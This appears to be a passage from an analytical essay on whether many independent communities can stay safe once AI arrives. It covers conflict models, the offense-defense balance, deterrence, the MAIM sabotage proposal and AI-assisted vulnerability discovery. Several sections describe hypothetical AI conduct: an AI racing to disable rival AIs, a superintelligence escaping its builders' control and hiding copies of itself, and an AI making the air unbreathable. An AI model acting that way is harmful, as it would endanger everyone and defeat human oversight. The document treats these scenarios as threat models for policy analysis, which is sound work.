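The exponent m is the decisiveness parameter. A community that fights twice as hard as its rival gets 59 percent at m = 0.5, 67 percent at m = 1 and 80 percent at m = 2. As *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) notes, scaling both efforts by the same factor leaves the odds unchanged, so two communities that both double their armies become poorer without either gaining an advantage.

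Hirshleifer concluded that anarchy lasts only if the returns to fighting diminish strongly (m is low enough) and incomes stay above the minimum needed for survival.

The reason for the condition on m is easiest to see when communities draw on their own resources to fight. Suppose two communities devote the same fraction of their resources to fighting, and one starts with 55 percent of the total. At m = 0.5, its share shrinks to 52.5 percent after one round of fighting and 50.3 percent after four. At m = 2, it grows to 60 percent after one round and 96 percent after four. Small advantages fade when m is below 1, but when m is above 1 they grow until one community owns nearly everything.

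Well before m reaches 1, incomes can fall too low for communities to survive. If N equally strong communities each choose how much to spend on fighting so as to be best off in the long run, each spends m(N − 1)/(N − m) of its resources. With two communities, that is a third at m = 0.5 and 82 percent at m = 0.9. With 200, the shares are 50 and 90 percent, because each community has 199 others to take from. If every community needs 30 percent of its resources to stay alive, two can coexist up to an m of about 0.82, but 200 only up to about 0.70. In this respect, an order of many communities is more fragile than an order of two, even if all of them are the same size.

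When anarchy fails, Hirshleifer expects either hierarchy, in which somebody rules, or what he calls amorphy, in which nobody holds anything long enough to defend it. Fish in the open sea, for example, eat what they find and move on. Neither outcome leaves much of a framework, because a community needs a place of its own to live by its own rules.

Weak communities may do better than one would guess. Caruso's *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict* works through a model by Hirshleifer in which two parties fight over what they produce and the decisiveness parameter m is 1. If one has resources of 120 and the other 80, each spends 50 on weapons and ends up with 50. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side gives up less by fighting, so it spends a larger share of its resources on weapons and catches up. Incomes stay equal until one side has three times the resources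 of the other. This helps small communities, but the two sides spend half their combined resources on weapons, and the poorer side has the stronger incentive to arm.

Complete disarmament is unstable under the ratio formula, because a side that arms even slightly takes everything from an unarmed neighbor. According to Caruso, the economist Stergios Skaperdas found that both sides may choose to have no weapons if fighting is ineffective enough and a different contest function is used, in which an unarmed side still keeps a share.

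Dowd (1997), in *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order*, objects that Hirshleifer studied only one kind of anarchy, in which people settle disputes by violence. This is a fair complaint about Hirshleifer's title, and communities that have arbitrated peacefully for decades may never come near his equilibrium. The model is still useful for describing what they would fall back on if arbitration failed. Its bigger gap concerns catastrophic weapons. In the model, people fight to take things, so it leaves out attackers who would release a virus to kill everyone. An order in which no community could conquer another would pass Hirshleifer's test, but such an attack could still destroy it in a week.

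### Is easier attack always worse?

Jervis and Hirshleifer suggest that communities are worse off the easier it is to attack. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argue that the relationship is U-shaped. In their model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. A strong advantage for defense is best, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. A strong advantage for attack makes war likely, but the wars tend to be small and quick and do little damage. States do worst in between, where deterring an attack takes many weapons and any wars are long and destructive. Their historical examples include the Warring States periods in China and Japan, Napoleonic Europe and the two world wars.

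This result probably no longer holds once a single war can kill everyone. The following figures are invented, but they reproduce the U-shape and show what it depends on. The last column adds a 1 percent chance that any given war kills everyone, counted as a loss of 10,000.

| Balance | Yearly cost of arms | Chance of war per year | Cost of a war | Expected yearly cost | With a 1% chance that a war kills everyone |
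|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defensive advantage | 5 | 1% | 200 | 7 | 8 |
| In between | 30 | 10% | 200 | 50 | 60 |
| Strong offensive advantage | 10 | 50% | 40 | 30 | 80 |

A strong offensive advantage is better than the middle position when wars carry no risk of extinction, but it becomes the worst of the three positions once the chance that a war kills everyone passes 0.5 percent. Frequent wars are tolerable only as long as they stay small, which can't be assumed when catastrophic weapons are cheap.

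The U-shape is a result about welfare, so pluralism may not benefit even where it holds. Quick wars are often quick because the loser stops existing as a separate state. China's Warring States period ended when one state, Qin, had conquered the rest.

### When the threat of retaliation works

Communities can also keep the peace by threatening to punish whoever attacks. Let d be the chance that the others detect an attack, work out who was responsible and punish them. A community that weighs costs and benefits will hold back if

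d × penalty > (1 − d) × gain

If a successful attack would bring a gain of 10 and the penalty is 100, d has to exceed 10/110, or about 9 percent. With a penalty of only 10, it has to exceed 50 percent.

After its bomb failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in Brighton in 1984, the Irish Republican Army said that it had to be lucky only once, while its targets would have to be lucky always. Computer security specialists have also described an attacker's dilemma, in which an intruder has to stay hidden at every stage of an operation while the defender needs to notice only one clue. Staying hidden is harder in a larger operation. If each member of a plot has a 1 percent chance of giving it away, through guilt, carelessness or a quarrel, a plot of ten people has an almost 10 percent chance of being discovered, which is just enough to deter it at the stakes above. For a plot of 100, the chance is 63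 percent. Repeated attempts add to the risk, and so does uncertainty about how much the defenders can see.

This is the best argument that an order of many communities can do without a ruler. If most of them help watch for attacks and are willing to join in punishing one, attacking is a bad bet for anyone who weighs the odds. But the argument works best against large operations, and AI lets small groups carry out catastrophic attacks. Each task a machine takes over removes someone who might have talked, so a plot of three people, with AI doing the rest of the work, comes to light only 3 percent of the time on the same assumptions.

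Retaliation also fails to deter the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would cause mass destruction whatever the penalty, however good detection is. It fails in much the same way when it punishes the wrong people. If three members of a community of 5,000 release a virus, retaliation against the community also harms 4,997 people who had no part in the attack, and the three may not care about them.

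Deterrence also depends on attribution. An outbreak that kills millions is impossible to miss, but if investigators can trace only one in 20 such outbreaks to its source, d is 5 percent, well short of the 9 percent required. False accusations weaken deterrence further, because it depends on how much worse a community fares if it attacks than if it doesn't. Suppose d is 20 percent, but an innocent community also has a 15 percent chance of being blamed for another's attack. Attacking then has an expected value of 8 − 20 = −12, and staying peaceful has an expected value of −15, so the community does better by attacking, even though the chance of punishment is more than twice what the simple inequality requires.

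Finally, a first strike may disable those who would have punished the attacker. If a surprise attack has a 95 percent chance of disarming everybody able to retaliate, the chance of punishment is at most 5 percent, even when everyone knows who did it. Missile submarines mattered so much in the Cold War because they were likely to survive such an attack. Jervis adds that one side's submarine-based missiles could not destroy the other's, so each side could build as many as it wanted without forcing the other to respond. In a framework, the number of communities is a partial substitute for submarines, since an attacker would have to disable many communities at once to avoid retaliation. But each surviving community would prefer that another one retaliate.

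A weapon that would also harm its user gives a community a reason not to use it, even without the threat of retaliation. For example, a community that cares about its members and knows it has no vaccine has good reason not to release a virus, whether or not anyone could trace it. This deterrent does not prevent accidental releases, and it disappears once the community believes it has a vaccine.

### Is building a superintelligence already a threat?

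A community that builds a superintelligence gives its neighbors two reasons to worry, even if it has no plan to attack anyone. It could lose control of the AI, or it could keep control and use the AI against them. In Jervis's terms, the neighbors cannot tell whether the project is offensive or defensive, because the same system could design a vaccine or a virus, and the builders may not yet know what they will use it for.

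How worried the neighbors should be depends on timing. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model an AI that reaches a dangerous level of capability first and wants to disable all its potential rivals. It succeeds if

attack time < lag + defense time

where the lag is how far the next AI is behind, and the other two are the times needed to prepare an attack and a defense. The time it takes to develop such an AI drops out, because the model assumes it is the same for everyone. If the lag averages 60 days, an attack takes about 6 days and a defense about 3, the leader wins almost every time. If the lag averages 15 days and an attack takes about 30, its chance is about 0.3 percent. A defender who can work as fast as the attacker still loses if it starts late.

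The model is about AIs pursuing their own goals, but the inequality applies equally to communities that use AIs as weapons. If small communities depend on open-weight models, and these trail the best closed models by about four months, any attack that takes less than four months to prepare would arrive before the small communities had a comparable system. A lag in test scores may be a poor guide to a lag in defense, however. The model also leaves out the possibility that the leader doesn't want to attack, though its neighbors can't be sure whether it does.

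*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that nobody can count AI capability the way one counts planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead and go to war, each expecting to win. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find hidden submarines or build a missile defense that stops every missile, which would take away a rival's ability to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that groundless fears of a first strike could still make states quick to attack. The outbreak of the First World War in 1914 supports their point.

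Fear of falling behind also affects how carefully people build AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whose deterrence proposal is described below, recall that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They worry that officials in an AI race would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

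There is a reasonable case for treating the buildup itself as a threat, since by the time the neighbors have proof of hostile intent, they may be unable to do anything about it. But almost any fast technological progress can shift the balance of power, and if that were enough to count as aggression, every successful community would give the others a pretext for war. Jervis describes an old version of the argument, in which the Austrian statesman Metternich justified supervising the Italian states on the ground that a false step inside one might disturb the peace of another. His doctrine gave great powers a duty to oversee small ones. Britain, an island with little to fear from revolutions abroad, rejected it. A framework that accepted the doctrine in general would leave communities very little self-government.

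A narrower rule would treat a project as a threat only if it could deliberately or accidentally leave other communities no chance to respond. Superintelligence fits that description much better than a new factory or a better school system. Whether such a threat would make using force first permissible is a separate moral question.

### Deterrence by mutual sabotage

States may act before the moral question is settled. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, because a superintelligence would threaten their survival whether or not the state that built it kept control of it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

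They describe a series of escalating responses that starts with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with the training data or the model so that the finished AI disappoints. Training is unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, which makes sabotage harder to detect. The later steps are open cyberattacks on a datacenter's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. The builder would find it hard to protect itself. Datacenters above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. Putting them underground would make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

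Hendrycks and colleagues don't think such a standoff would remain stable without deliberate effort. In 1972 the superpowers limited missile defenses by treaty so that both would remain vulnerable to retaliation, and the authors want a similar understanding against fortifying datacenters. They also recommend stating in advance which acts would provoke which response, building datacenters far from cities, and using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services. They want to keep AI chips away from rogue regimes and extremists because MAIM deters only rational actors.

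MAIM has one advantage over ordinary deterrence. Rivals sabotage the project before the dangerous capability exists, so the builder cannot use that capability to destroy them first. But the penalty is also smaller, because the builder risks losing its project rather than its cities. If the builder would gain 100 from superintelligence and lose 10 from a ruined project, the threat deters it only if sabotage is more than 91 percent likely to succeed. Threatening other assets would increase the penalty, but also the risk of war.

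Sabotage can still delay a builder it does not deter, but it has to keep working. If each attempt has an 80 percent chance of success and the builder starts a new project each time it is sabotaged, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one of five projects gets through. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the viability of repeated sabotage as an open question about this regime. It also asks whether leaders would carry out an attack, and notes that governments may develop the methods too slowly. Security at the projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI but weak enough for rival states to observe the work and interfere.

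Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, prefer deterrence to a race because mutual threats slow both sides down instead of speeding them up. But they worry that AI may make projects so resistant to hacking and infiltration that covert sabotage stops working. Only the threat of missiles would then remain, a situation they call "dangerously unstable".

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They want states to avoid missile strikes by expanding their arsenals of cyberattacks against AI projects, and to keep those projects from becoming too secure by agreeing not to fortify them. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades, and they expect it to give states an incentive to accept verification. These are sensible answers, but a larger arsenal helps only while attackers can outpace the defenders' software, and an agreement against fortifying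 buildings does not stop anyone from fixing security flaws. A state could hardly promise to leave its most valuable computers open to intruders, since criminals would use the same openings.

The historical record on whether rivals would follow through is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a covert attempt to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment program. They also note that Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes to stop the rise of the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries went on to build large arsenals. These cases are stronger evidence that states consider preventing a rival's breakthrough than that they act to prevent it.

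MAIM fits a world of two or three superpowers better than a framework of 200 communities. Under MAIM, a state can expect sabotage if "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", which brings back the unilateralist's curse. If ten states are able to sabotage a harmless project, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will sabotage it. Most of the 200 could not sabotage anything themselves, so a few large states would in effect decide what the rest may build, which is closer to Metternich's arrangement than to Nozick's.

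It also depends on projects being few and easy to see. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might help in the "far future", when development needs less computing power. If the computation needed for a given capability is falling about sixfold a year, that time may come soon. Spy satellites are not much use for finding a project that fits in an ordinary office building.

### What a finished superintelligence could do

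Every kind of deterrence discussed here assumes that the victims can survive an attack, find the attacker, and reach something the attacker has. A community with a superintelligence might be able to prevent all three. It could move factories underground or into space, keep copies of the AI there, and build more capacity out of sight. It could then attack once, with a weapon nobody had prepared for. It might be willing to accept retaliation that misses the hidden copies. The AI also would not need hundreds of human helpers, so few people could reveal the plan.

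Some of this may be harder than it sounds. Factories need energy and materials, rockets are conspicuous, and other communities with comparable AIs would be watching for both. Fearon's point about countermeasures also has some force, although it is strongest for weapons that people can already imagine. The objection is most convincing when one community is far ahead, which is also when Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality favors the attacker. If several communities reached this level within days of each other, each might have enough to lose, and be able to watch the others well enough, for the threat of retaliation to keep deterring attacks for a while.

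Even then, the balance could tip whenever one of them made a discovery that the rest had not. Sabotage and threats are therefore much more promising before the first superintelligence exists than after. If they fail to prevent it, the other communities' safety will depend less on the threats they can make than on whether their defenses can withstand an attack designed by a superintelligence.

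## How growing capability shifts the balance between attack and defense

AI will probably make communities better at both attacking and defending. Even if it doubled both abilities everywhere, the balance between them would often shift. For example, when two armies of 1,000 soldiers face each other across a long border, most of it is unguarded, so a surprise attack will probably find a gap. If both armies grow to a million, there may be no gaps left. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) works out when growth on both sides favors attackers and when it favors defenders.

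### Two ways to measure the balance

Like Hirshleifer, they start from a contest success function. Let A be the attacker's investment, D the defender's, and S a measure of the attacker's success, such as the territory captured. The function F gives the success an attacker can expect for any pair of investments:

E[S] = F(A, D)

The usual definition of the balance is a single ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome defenses worth $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. This assumes that $6 million would be just enough against $2 million, and so on at every level of spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe drop that assumption and let the balance depend on how much the defender has invested. They measure it in two ways:

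- Ratio-for-success is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that would give the attacker a chosen level of success S*, or D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}.
- Success-from-a-ratio is the success an attacker can expect at a fixed ratio of investments. If the defender invests R times as much as the attacker, it is F(D/R, D).

A higher value of either means attacking is easier. In some conflicts, the value rises with D while investments are low and falls once they are high, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling. They treat the advantage of striking first as a separate matter, although Jervis counted it as part of the balance.

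### An invasion across ten crossings

In their model of a ground invasion, the attacker chooses where to concentrate its troops. The defender can't tell where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. Defenders have an edge wherever the two sides meet in equal strength. Only so many troops can usefully fight at one point, because crowded units get in each other's way and make easy targets for artillery.

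Suppose a border has ten crossings, each with room for 10,000 attackers, and the attacker loses two soldiers for each defender overcome. If both armies have 10,000 soldiers, the attacker sends everyone to one crossing, where they meet 1,000 defenders. The attacker loses 2,000 soldiers and 8,000 get through. If both armies grow to 20,000, the attacker can fill two crossings and 12,000 get through. At 40,000 each, only 8,000 get through, and at 50,000 none do, because every crossing now has 5,000 defenders, enough to stop the 10,000 attackers who can fit. Against that many defenders, even an invading army of a million would fail, at least in a model without second waves.

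France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe find it plausible that France's defense would have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much. In 1944 Allied deception forced the German army to spread its troops over many possible landing sites. With far larger forces on both sides, the Germans could have held all of those sites more comfortably. Nobody can test these counterfactuals, but they illustrate the mechanism outside the model.

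### A program with 100 flaws

In a cyberattack, the weak points are flaws in software. Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day if the people responsible for the software don't yet know about it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a system has N flaws, attacker and defender search for them independently, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. The expected number of zero-days in the attacker's hands is then

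E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds the same share s of them. The attacker finds 100 × s flaws. The defender misses a share 1 − s of those, so the attacker can expect 100 × s × (1 − s) usable flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Attacker's expected unpatched flaws | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
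| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 1% |

When the attacker and defender each find only a few of the 100 flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use almost everything it discovers. As both search harder, the number of flaws the attacker can use rises to 25 and then falls toward zero. Outspending the defender does not help once the defender has fixed all 100 flaws, even if the attacker knows every one.

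The independence assumption may overstate how many flaws attackers can use, because two sides using the same AI tool will tend to find the same flaws. If each side finds half the flaws and their findings overlap completely, the attacker would have no usable flaws instead of 25. For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automated search ambiguous. The defender would lose the benefit of this overlap if the attacker had a newer model, since that model might find flaws the defender's can't.

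In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla concludes from its own AI search of Firefox that the browser's defects are finite and that its developers can finally find them all. Mozilla argues that attackers gain when expert humans can find flaws that machines can't, because an attacker can spend months looking for a single flaw. That advantage shrinks once machines can find every flaw cheaply. Mozilla had also seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, which is some evidence against an endless supply of flaws that no human could find.

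### Why defenders may never catch up

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee offensive-then-defensive scaling. Fully covering a weak point must defeat an attack there. With enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every weak point. With less investment, the attacker must be able to find one that the defender has covered badly. The attack must achieve something if it succeeds at even one point, and nothing if it fails at all of them.

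Covering every weakness is often the hardest part of defense, because real systems keep changing. Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that new features, suppliers' updates and even security fixes can introduce new flaws. If ten flaws appear each month and last two months on average, about 20 will be open at any time, however long the defender has been searching. Mozilla warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, and that its bugs could grow more complex faster than AI gets better at finding them.

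Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, show how the defender's prospects differ between a fixed set of flaws and a growing one. They assume that each remaining flaw has at least a probability ε of being found in each round of testing, that repairs work, and that later updates don't undo them. If there are N flaws and no new ones appear, the chance that any remain after t rounds is at most N × (1 − ε)^t. At 5 percent per round, 180 rounds are enough to be 99 percent sure that all of 100 flaws are fixed, and 360 rounds are enough for a million. If the set grows without limit, the defender still fixes each flaw eventually, but there may never be a time when all of them are fixed.

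The balance depends on speed as well as coverage. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats open flaws as a queue waiting for repair. In this model, the usual number of open flaws stays the same if AI speeds up everything fourfold, including the arrival of new flaws, but grows substantially if AI helps only attackers.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) is less reassuring about equal speed-ups. In its main model, attackers who exploit an open flaw draw in others. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both the rate at which the defender discovers flaws and the defender's spare patching capacity. Otherwise, a few flaws that stay open for a very long time attract so many attackers that the average becomes infinite.

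An equal speed-up can cross this threshold because the number of attackers grows at the rate they join minus the rate they leave. For example, if attackers join at a rate of 3 and leave at a rate of 2, net growth is 1, and a discovery rate of 2 exceeds it. If the joining and discovery rates double while the leaving rate stays the same, net growth rises to 4, and the new discovery rate of 4 no longer exceeds it. The infinite average depends on an unlimited supply of attackers, and it disappears in a second version where they gradually lose interest. But the warning that patching and discovery both have to keep up doesn't depend on that assumption.

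A patch also protects nobody until people install it. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees with Mozilla that the technology favors defenders if they can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Many companies have spent little on security because attackers had few skilled people and better targets. That reasoning no longer holds as AI makes attacks easier. Small communities in a framework may be in the same position, and an attacker can ignore 190 well-defended communities and target the ten that have installed nothing.

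When a single success is fatal, the right measure of risk is the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw, not the expected number of flaws. At 99 percent coverage, the attacker in the example expects only one usable flaw but has a 63 percent chance of having at least one. Cutting that chance to 1 percent takes 99.99 percent coverage. Attacks that need several flaws are easier to stop. Stuxnet used four zero-days in Windows. If every attack on the program in the example needed four flaws, the attacker would have about a 2 percent chance of having enough at 99 percent coverage.

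### Weak points that run out and weak points that don't

In missile defense, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth to keep favoring the attacker. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at, and every missile that gets past it hits the target. If the attacker launches ten missiles and the defender fires ten interceptors, two missiles hit on average. With 1,000 of each, 200 hit. Covering every possible trajectory would require a wall of interceptors around the target, and they would probably get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible but not certain that defensive drones would do better, because drones can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn.

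Defenders may also find weak points that they can't close for good. In draft notes on economic models of attack and defense, Cunningham distinguishes holes that can be plugged from holes that can only be guarded. A plugged hole needs no further attention, so better search on both sides favors the defender, who eventually has no holes left to plug. If every hole needs a guard, better search favors the attacker, because the number of known holes grows faster than the number of guards.

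Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for future work. If each engineered virus needs its own vaccine, defenders would need a practically endless number of vaccines. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) adds that even a very capable AI for predicting proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model helped to develop. In that case, defenders could lose even if they had better AI than the attacker.

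| Threat | Can defenders cover every weak point? | What happens as both sides grow |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in a program that never changes | Yes, if they search long enough | Attackers gain at first, then defenders |
| Flaws in a program under constant development | Only if they find and fix flaws faster than new ones appear | Depends on which side speeds up more |
| Missiles aimed at one target | Probably not | More missiles get through |
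| Viruses that each need a separate vaccine | No | Attackers probably gain |

A threat can belong in a different row depending on what the defender chooses to protect. There may be endless possible viruses, but they enter the body by only a few routes, so clean air protects people from an airborne virus even if nobody has identified it.

Layers are another way to cope with weak points that never run out. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers n layers of defense, each of which fails with probability p. If layers and attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of N attacks gets through every layer is

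1 − (1 − p^n)^N

Even if each layer of defense fails 43 percent of the time, ten layers keep the chance that any of five attacks succeeds at about 0.1 percent. Keeping it there against a million attacks takes only 25 layers. But this holds only if the layers fail independently. If there is a 1 percent chance that they all share a flaw the attacker can find, adding layers cannot bring the risk below 1 percent.

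Lohn also considers attackers who learn from each attempt, so that a layer stays broken once they have beaten it. They will get through eventually unless the defender catches them first. With 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, and a 5 percent chance of detecting each attempt, the chance that at least one of 100,000 attackers succeeds is just under 5 percent. Doubling the number of layers cuts that chance to about two in 100 million.

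### Tabarrok's argument that the balance rarely changes

The essayist Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that AI will upset the balance, because earlier technological revolutions apparently did not. His main evidence is the share of people who died in war each year between 1400 and 2013. It varies widely from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and airstrikes. Since the 1970s computing has become about ten million times cheaper, but hackers have not taken over the internet. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable increase in biological attacks.

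Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. Invaders have to hold what they conquer and hackers have to protect their own systems, so a technology that makes attacking easier also exposes the people who use it. In *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* (2024), he adds that defenders adjust, because they can afford to spend more on countermeasures when a new weapon endangers more. If $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the carrier's owner will buy any countermeasure that costs less than $10 billion.

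In *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, O'Keefe (2024) replies that war deaths do not measure the balance, because a strong defense can make wars longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. He suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, while the four most powerful groups 100,000 years ago surely controlled far less than 1 percent. This concentration of territory is more worrying for a pluralist order than the trend in war deaths, because death rates can stay flat for centuries while most independent communities disappear.

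A brief advantage may also be enough for an attacker, because a conquered people gains nothing if its conqueror later has to go on the defensive. An attacker who expects the advantage to be brief also has a reason to hurry. An AI might not have to defend itself against its own weapons. O'Keefe gives the example of an AI that no longer needs people to maintain it and makes the air unbreathable. One reader of his essay argues that wars between humans are a poor guide, since the victors nearly always wanted a livable world afterward. O'Keefe agrees that this changes the calculation dramatically, but he still thinks it is useful to ask which human defenses an AI would have to overcome.

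His claim that the worst wars have become deadlier is weaker. No war before 1600 killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people worldwide, and wars that deadly have happened several times a century since. But another reader replied that earlier wars were just as destructive for the countries involved and simply involved less of the world at once. The English Civil War, for example, killed about 4.5 percent of the population but hardly affected the global death rate. O'Keefe called this a good point. It is little reassurance for the 200 communities, though, because a war that reached all of them at once would leave nobody outside it to help.

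Tabarrok is right that cheaper technology doesn't automatically lead to more attacks, and anyone who predicts a sudden change should explain why this time is different. An article from the US National Defense University (NDU Press 2021) describes the same history as a constantly shifting balance, but attributes the shifts to social, economic and political changes as well as technology. Both of Tabarrok's explanations fail for catastrophic weapons. The apocalyptic residual has little it wants to defend. Willingness to pay doesn't help if no countermeasure exists before the first attack, and in a framework each community would rather another paid for it.

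### Can anyone measure the balance?

Tabarrok and O'Keefe disagree partly because the concept of an offense-defense balance is vague. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it often makes more sense to speak of "an" offense-defense balance than "the" balance, since the balance depends on who is fighting, how, and for what. Two states might be safe from each other's armies but helpless against each other's missiles. Lohn's earlier *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists asymmetries that favor each side. For example, attackers need to succeed only once, but they have to penetrate all of the defenses to do so. There is no obvious way to combine these asymmetries into a single measure of the balance.

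Experts have often misjudged the balance between attack and defense, even for weapons already in use, as they did before 1914. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the effects of new kinds of weapon are especially hard to forecast, because armies work out the tactics by trial and error. They expect forecasts to be more successful for changes that only scale up what attackers and defenders already do, the kind their own model covers.

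In *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, Schneier says he can give only "a qualitative hand-wavy answer" when asked whether attackers or defenders are winning on the internet. He welcomes a framework by Jason Healey and Tarang Jain that tracks trends in threats, vulnerabilities and consequences instead of trying to measure an absolute level. This approach seems right because nobody can say whether the world as a whole favors attack, but we can often tell whether defenders of a particular system are closing its weak points faster than new ones appear.

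### How long the danger lasts

If the weak points can run out, a framework may lose its stability for a while and regain it later. The danger depends heavily on how long the instability lasts. If each of the 200 communities has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk of at least one is 18 percent in a single year and 63 percent over five. The transition may do harm even without a catastrophe, since *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* finds that ordinary states do worst when neither attack nor defense has a strong advantage.

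Faster progress shortens the dangerous period but can make it more intense. Suppose both sides can at first find 1 percent of the flaws in the 100-flaw program, and that this share doubles every year. The attacker can expect at least one usable flaw until the defender finds 99 percent, which takes about 6.6 years. If the share doubles every six months, it takes about 3.3 years.

If defenders get every improvement a year later than attackers, the dangerous period lasts a year longer in both cases. At the worst moment, the attacker then has 50 usable flaws if capability doubles every year and 75 if it doubles every six months, compared with 25 when the two sides keep pace. Slowing AI down for everyone would therefore lower the peak but prolong the danger. Giving defenders earlier access would lower the peak and shorten the danger, as long as they used it. The *International AI Safety Report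 2026* likewise treats the future balance as depending partly on choices about model access, research funding and deployment standards.

If the weak points never run out, waiting will not restore stability, and the order needs a different kind of defense or a way to keep the capability from spreading. Even after defenders master one threat, another can emerge, because a new kind of attack brings new weak points. A framework might then go through several dangerous periods. Three year-long periods, each with an 18 percent risk of catastrophe, would carry a combined 45 percent chance of catastrophe.

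## Attack and defense in software and biology by late 2026

By late 2026, researchers had many measurements of how AI affects attack and defense in software. They had only a few for biology, although a small community could probably do the most harm there.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not release it to the public. Instead, it started Project Glasswing, a large practical test of giving defenders a head start. The program gave access to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had a comparable model.

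The first results mostly concern defense. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic said it was withholding the model because no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

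Anthropic benefits if people think its models are powerful, so outside checks matter. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. Exploiting a flaw means working out how to use it to crash or take over a program. Attackers need both skills, while defenders mostly need to find flaws, although a working exploit helps them confirm that a flaw is real.

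To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Only one of the benchmarks was explicitly about defense, so the index is evidence about attack.

The gain in finding flaws was harder to judge. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for running the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In the widely used program curl, which several AI scanners had reportedly already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage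 in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and ranked flaws better by severity. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models "just not true" and objected that Anthropic would not release details.

The curl result is also mildly encouraging for defenders. If a much stronger model finds almost nothing new in a heavily searched program, its flaws may be running out, as Garfinkel and Dafoe assume in their scaling model.

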